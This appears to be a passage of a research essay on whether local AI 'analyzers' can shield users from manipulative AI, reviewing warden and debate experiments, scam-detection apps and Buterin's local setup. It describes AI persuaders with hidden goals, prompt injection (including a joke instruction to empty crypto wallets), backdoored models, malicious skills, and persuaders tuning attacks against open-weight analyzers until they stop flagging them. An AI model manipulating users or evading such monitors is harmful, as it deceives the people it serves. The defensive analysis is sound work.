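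Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help: which candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to their files to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. In those two, participants made the choice that served the hidden goal 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The warden helped least in the hiring task, where the difference was not statistically significant.

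The defender, called the warden, ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than the adversary's Gemini 3 Flash, which Google released about six months later. Kokotajlo and Davidson had disagreed about a lag of that length. In this experiment, the warden still provided a good deal of protection despite the lag, but the result applies only to the pace of progress in 2025.

Wachowiak and colleagues tested wider gaps in capability between warden and adversary in simulations, with AI models playing the users. Without a warden, adversaries reached their goals in 34.7 per cent of conversations. A warden as capable as the adversary cut this to 10.8 per cent, and the least capable model in the same family cut it to 13.5 per cent, so most of the benefit came from having any warden at all. A separate comparison used strong adversaries, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight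 model small enough to run on a laptop, was one of the two wardens that best combined stopping manipulation with leaving honest advice alone.

That result is encouraging for a local analyzer, but simulated users are a poor guide to real ones. Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model predicted human decisions well. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical also worked about as well as some of the wardens, which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from a general warning.

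The main drawback is false alarms. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. In the investment task, the warden sometimes treated an honest broker's interest in the best average return as a possible trick. A warden that prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 hostile conversations and causes 8.6 in every 100 honest ones does more good than harm only if more than about 20 per cent of conversations are hostile (8.6/(35 + 8.6)). This assumes that giving in to a hostile AI is as bad as rejecting good advice. If giving in is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to about 2 per cent.

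False alarms may do less harm than measured, because some of the choices counted as wrong were reasonable. In the file task, for example, users often offered an honest assistant a few specific files instead of a whole folder. Still, most people's conversations with AI are presumably honest, so an analyzer that runs all day needs a low false-alarm rate even more than a high detection rate.

### Two AIs before one judge

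A warden advises the user but never confronts the persuader, whereas it would in the debates that Davidson and Finnveden discussed. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about long stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly after a debate and 60 per cent without help. Weaker AI judges answered 76 per cent correctly after a debate and 48 per cent without help.

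*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used only AI judges and a wider range of tasks. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had read something the judge had not, but otherwise the results of that comparison were mixed.

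These findings support both Finnveden's view that debate has limits and Davidson's view that it can work. Debate does well when the deciding evidence is a passage that someone can quote. But the models on both sides of these experiments were equally strong. In Buterin's proposal, the honest side has the weaker model, and a persuader outside the laboratory doesn't have to give that side equal time.

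### Correcting false beliefs

Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions. Something similar exists for more ordinary false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it. Participants' belief in the theory fell unusually far for this kind of research, and the effect was still there two months later.

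In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) looked for the reason by changing one feature of the conversation at a time in an experiment with 1,290 Americans. Halving the length of the AI's replies, presenting the exchange as a debate, and announcing that the AI would try to change the person's mind all made no detectable difference. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence and reasoning had a detectable effect, reducing the average drop in belief from 10.9 to 3.8 points on a 100-point scale.

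In a second experiment, with 903 people, GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 for a conversation about an unrelated topic. A single message tailored to the participant had about 79 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. This matters for an analyzer because its user may be willing to read one note but not to have a second long conversation.

Telling participants the AI's aim roughly halved its persuasive effect in Orchinik and Rand's political experiments, but apparently not when the topic was conspiracy theories. The studies differ in several ways, but one plausible reason is that the evidence on most conspiracy theories favors one side, while political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides. If so, suspicious users can still accept a well-supported correction.

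AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially, and the one arguing for the truth was not consistently more persuasive. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. These results count against the hope that an honest analyzer can make up for weaker ability just by telling the truth.

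Two other findings from the study are more hopeful. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, though whoever runs the persuader decides whether to use this safeguard. Later corrections also reversed the false beliefs. An analyzer could offer such corrections after its user had heard a persuader's case, but in the experiment the persuader had no chance to reply to them.

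### A better test of the fourth premise

The warden experiment supports the fourth premise, that an analyzer improves its user's judgement, but only for short decisions with a known best answer. The studies of warnings and disclosures show only that people become harder to persuade, not that their judgement improves.

All the defensive experiments used consenting participants, brief exposure and models that newer ones have since surpassed. The persuaders also made little effort to defeat the defence. Wachowiak's adversary never saw the warden's notes, so it could not answer them. A more capable persuader might tell users that such tools are paranoid. If the analyzer were an open-weight model, the persuader could download a copy and practise against it until it no longer flagged the persuader's messages.

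The warden trial did not test a local model on people either, since Gemini 2.5 Flash runs on Google's servers. A direct test of Buterin's idea would run open-weight analyzers of several sizes on participants' own computers and test them against the strongest available persuader. The researchers would describe the analyzer to the persuader and allow time for practice against it. Other participants would get no help, a fixed warning, or an analyzer as strong as the persuader. The persuader would argue for the truth in half of the conversations, so that participants who distrusted everything would do as badly as those who believed everything. The questions would include forecasts that could later be checked against events, and the researchers would contact everyone again after several months.

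Such an experiment would show how quickly the benefit shrinks as the capability gap grows, and whether it ever falls below the benefit of a one-paragraph warning. It still could not include a superhuman persuader. But if even a small gap removed most of the benefit, Buterin's "slightly less" capable analyzer would offer little protection well before superintelligence.

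## Systems already in use, from scam checkers to Buterin's own laptop

Millions of people already have a basic analyzer on their phones, built to catch fraud. Buterin's example in July 2025 was Message Checker, a free app from the Taiwanese company Gogolook. The company released it in Taiwan in October 2023, after launching it in Brazil.

### Scam checkers on phones

Message Checker reads notifications from apps such as LINE, Messenger and Instagram. According to mashdigi's *Gogolook launches a new anti-fraud app*, it checks links against Gogolook's database of high-risk websites, cryptocurrency addresses through the blockchain monitor Chainsight, and suspicious messages through fact-checking organizations. Buterin says the scanning happens on the phone, though other people have to compile the lists. The tracking site AppGoblin's *Message Checker* page lists 1.1 million installs. Neither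 mashdigi nor AppGoblin reports how many scams the app catches or how often it flags an honest message.

A list helps only if somebody has already reported the link or debunked the rumour, so, like Community Notes, it can do little about a message written for one reader. Buterin saw the app as a start and expected such tools to become more personal and powerful.

Google's Scam Detection for Android is more ambitious because it looks for suspicious patterns in a whole conversation. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explained in March 2025 that older filters try to stop a scammer before the conversation starts, but many scams begin innocently and turn harmful later. When the feature is on, an AI model on the phone analyzes what the caller says. If the caller demands gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates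 and shows a warning. Recent Pixel phones use Gemini Nano, a small Google model that did better than the alternatives in the company's tests. Google says it neither stores the audio nor sends it anywhere.

By February 2026 the version for text messages had reached more than 20 countries, and Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* credited Scam Detection with helping millions of users. Google was also using Gemini on its newest phones to look for romance baiting, in which a scammer spends a long time building a relationship before suggesting a fraudulent investment. Romance baiting is the closest thing these tools look for to the slow persuasion that worries Buterin, but it is easier to detect because the scammer eventually has to ask for money.

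Google's two announcements give no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Its help page, *Use Scam Detection*, says that the feature misses some scams and that detection relies on what is known about scammers' methods. Someone arguing skillfully that officials should trust a particular AI would not be using any of those methods.

Google illustrates the feature with the story of Majik B., an IT professional in California. A caller who seemed to be from his bank knew his name and address and described a suspicious charge. The warning made him pause, hang up and look at his bank's app, which showed no such charge. Google chose the story to promote its product, but it shows why a modest warning can be enough, even without proof that the call was a scam. Majik could check the claim with a source that the caller didn't control. An official wondering whether an AI is misaligned may have no such source.

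Scam Detection is on by default for text messages, so it protects people who never thought to look for it. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that defensive tools don't reach those who need them. For calls, users have to turn it on, and it beeps to let the other person know it is on. In both cases it ignores known contacts, which avoids many false alarms and intrusions. However, a victim who saved a romance scammer's number would presumably lose the protection. The same exemption could be a problem with a trusted assistant like Agent-5, which is much more like a contact than a stranger.

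Google also develops some of the world's most capable AI, so a person who feared manipulation by Google's own systems would want a different analyzer. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, uses a more independent arrangement, running an open-weight OpenAI model on a laptop with the internet connection switched off. Although OpenAI trained the model, Tang chooses the written policy that it compares any text with, and can read its explanation of the result.

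### What Buterin runs at home

Buterin runs AI on his own machines and has tried to do without companies' servers almost entirely. He describes the setup in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026), and warns readers not to copy it and assume it is secure. He built it to protect his privacy and his money, and did not test it against persuasion. It is still a useful case study, because few people have more skill, money or motivation to make local AI work.

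His main model was Qwen3.5 35B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 35 billion parameters. He also tried a version with 122 billion. The speeds he reported are in tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of a word:

| Machine | 35B model | 122B model |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with an NVIDIA 5090 graphics chip (24 GB of memory) | 90 | Does not run |
| Laptop with an AMD Ryzen AI Max Pro chip (128 GB) | 51 | 18 |
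| NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small desktop machine (128 GB) | 60 | 22 |

Buterin finds anything slower than 50 tokens a second too annoying to use, which rules out the larger model on all three machines. An analyzer's delay depends on how much the model reasons before it answers. If it wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each message, the user would wait about 22 seconds at 90 tokens a second and nearly two minutes at 18. The smaller model could therefore keep up with an email exchange, and perhaps with a slow chat.

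Its abilities were uneven. It wrote a flashcard app and a game of Snake at the first attempt, but failed at a harder piece of cryptographic code. Buterin eventually gave that task to Anthropic's Claude, which got it right the first time. When he asked for the walking distance from Paris to Rome and back, the small model answered 312.5 km instead of the correct 2,768 km.

Buterin concluded that laptops already do well at limited tasks such as transcription, summaries and translation, but that local AI is "far from powerful enough" for many of the tasks he cares about most, including programming and intellectual work. Checking a link is a limited task, but the hardest part of the analyzer's job, finding the flaw in an expert's argument, is intellectual work, so by his assessment local AI is probably not yet powerful enough for it.

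For harder tasks, he would let the local model send questions to a stronger one on a company's server. The local model would first remove private details from the question. Cryptography and a network that mixes up internet traffic would then hide who was asking and prevent the company from linking one question to the next. This would also help against persuasion, because a remote model with no information about the user can't tailor its answer to their weaknesses. But the user would still need a strong remote model other than the one under suspicion.

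Cost is another obstacle. Buterin admits that his laptops are expensive, and suggests that people who can't afford one pool their money with friends to buy one and share it. Governments could easily buy such laptops for the officials in his fallback plan.

### Attacks on the analyzer itself

Much of Buterin's setup is meant to limit what the model could do if somebody turned it against him. He runs it in a sandbox, which is software that lets a program see only the files he has chosen. A second program controls the model's access to his email and Signal accounts. The model can read messages and send notes to Buterin on its own, but he must approve any message to someone else before it is sent.

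Buterin tested this by asking the model to send a scam email. It refused the first time and advised him to reconsider the second time. These results are encouraging, but he wrote the request himself and wasn't trying hard to deceive the model, so they are weak evidence of how well it would spot a scam sent to him. He expected more sophisticated attacks to get through.

The attack he describes most fully is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message or web page to make an AI that reads them act against its user. Security researchers at HiddenLayer demonstrated it on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent (an AI that carries out tasks by using other software). They asked the agent to summarize some web pages, one of which contained a command to download and run a program. Buterin included a joke example in his own post. It told any AI reading it to empty its user's cryptocurrency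 wallets, then asked for worthless test coins instead.

An analyzer is particularly exposed to prompt injection because it has to read whatever the persuader writes. A sandbox can keep a hijacked analyzer from sending away files or money, but not from giving bad advice. The persuader may want only for the analyzer to call a misleading argument sound or to stay silent, and the analyzer can do either inside the sandbox.

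Buterin also worries about backdoors. Whoever trains a model can teach it to serve their interests when it meets a certain trigger and to behave normally otherwise. He points out that almost all "open" models are only open-weight, so users cannot inspect how they were trained. Running a model locally does not remove a backdoor, and testing is unlikely to reveal one unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

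The last threat comes from add-ons for AI agents called "skills", text files that contain instructions for using another program and often come with that program. Buterin quotes security researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15 per cent of the skills they had seen, and a description of one that silently sent data to its author's server. An analyzer that looks things up or reads messages from several apps needs such add-ons, and the user has to trust whoever wrote each one.

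These risks grow as people let AI act for them. In a Singapore talk transcribed in FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), Buterin said he had recently updated his record in Ethereum's naming system by having a local agent write the necessary script, which took it about five minutes. This let him avoid the website he would normally have used, which hackers could have tampered with. He said the new risks include prompt injection and the AI misunderstanding what it is doing. He suggested that within two years a user's bot might read offers from other bots, explain them and judge which to accept.

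### Requiring two approvals

Buterin's main safeguard for risky actions is to require approval from both the person and the model. He calls this the new two-factor confirmation, after the practice of logging in with both a password and a code. People can be absent-minded and don't study databases of scams, while models make mistakes and are vulnerable to attacks designed for them. He hopes the two will fail in different ways. The person can overrule the model, but only after a delay or extra effort. Payments totaling up to perhaps $100 a day can skip human approval.

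Suppose, for illustration, that the person wrongly approves 20 per cent of frauds and the model 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, the rule lets through only 2 per cent (0.20 × 0.10). If every fraud that fools the model also fools the person, 10 per cent get through, and requiring the person's approval as well as the model's adds no protection.

The person and the model also reject some honest requests. If the person wrongly refuses 2 per cent and the model 5 per cent, independently of each other, the rule blocks about 7 per cent of honest requests (1 − 0.98 × 0.95). Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are frauds. Compared with the person deciding alone, the rule stops about 1.8 more frauds and blocks about 49 more honest requests. The rule is worth having if a fraud does more than about 27 times as much harm as a blocked honest request. Large payments easily meet that condition,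 because losing one's savings is usually far more harmful than sending an honest payment a day late.

A capable persuader can make the errors coincide. Once it has fooled the model, the model's approval reassures the person, making them more likely to approve than the 20 per cent figure implies. Asking the person to decide before seeing the model's decision would reduce this effect.

The persuader can also practise on a copy of an open-weight analyzer and send only the messages that the analyzer approves. The analyzer could then miss close to 100 per cent of the frauds that arrive, instead of 10 per cent, and the combined error rate would rise to the person's 20 per cent or higher. Buterin would like many groups to maintain scam-detection models based on different principles, which would help because an attacker would not know which model a particular user had. But the models would need to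 have different weaknesses, and Demski suspected that companies' similar training methods would give them the same ones.

The two-approval rule suits payments because a payment happens at a definite moment, so software can hold it while the person checks the recipient. When a belief changes over several months, the software has no action to hold, and no single conversation stands out as risky. Giving the model a veto over its user's opinions would also conflict with the aim of protecting the user's independence.

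The rule might still help when a belief leads to an action that people can't undo, such as a committee's vote to give an AI control of a weapons system. By then the persuader may have won over the human voters, so their approval would be a weak safeguard. An objection from the model could at least delay the action, giving someone time to look for evidence from other sources.

### How far behind local models are

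Everything described so far depends on how capable the available open-weight models are. The best ones are only a few months behind the best models that companies sell. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight and closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

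The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in early November. It then grew by a day every day, and will keep growing until somebody releases a better open model, so release-day figures understate how far behind the models in use are. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. An American official who chose Ergo for fear of a backdoor in a Chinese model would therefore give up about three more months of progress.

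The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had reported a lag of four to seven months on the institute's own cyber tests, down from six to ten through most of 2025. These tests don't measure how well a model detects manipulation, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

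*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. An analyzer facing a new argument is much like a model taking a private test, so the longer estimate is probably the better guide.

None of these leading models fits on an ordinary laptop. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would need 550 GB of memory even if they were compressed to half a byte each, as is common. Buterin's machines had 24 or 128 GB. A government department or a group of friends with enough money could run Ergo on a shared server, but most individuals would have to use a much smaller model.

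In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models that fit on a single high-end gaming card lag the overall frontier by 6 to 12 months. Such a card then cost just under $2,500 and could hold a model with up to about 40 billion parameters, slightly more than Buterin's Qwen has. In Epoch's figures, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the lag was six or seven months on three tests and 12 months on LMArena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. LMArena is the most like ordinary conversation of the four. Epoch warned that the lag in practice might be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests.

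Phones are further behind. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which is small enough to run on a phone, matched GPT-4o on a programming test in spring 2026, nearly two years after GPT-4o came out. That is only one test, but it suggests a lag at least twice as long as that of a good gaming computer.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about whether even a six-month lag would be too long, and a personal analyzer on a laptop or phone would probably be at least that far behind. The real lag could be longer, because all these estimates start from the day a closed model became available to the public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In AI 2027, Agent-5 advises officials for months before the public can use it, which would add those months to the lag of any home analyzer.
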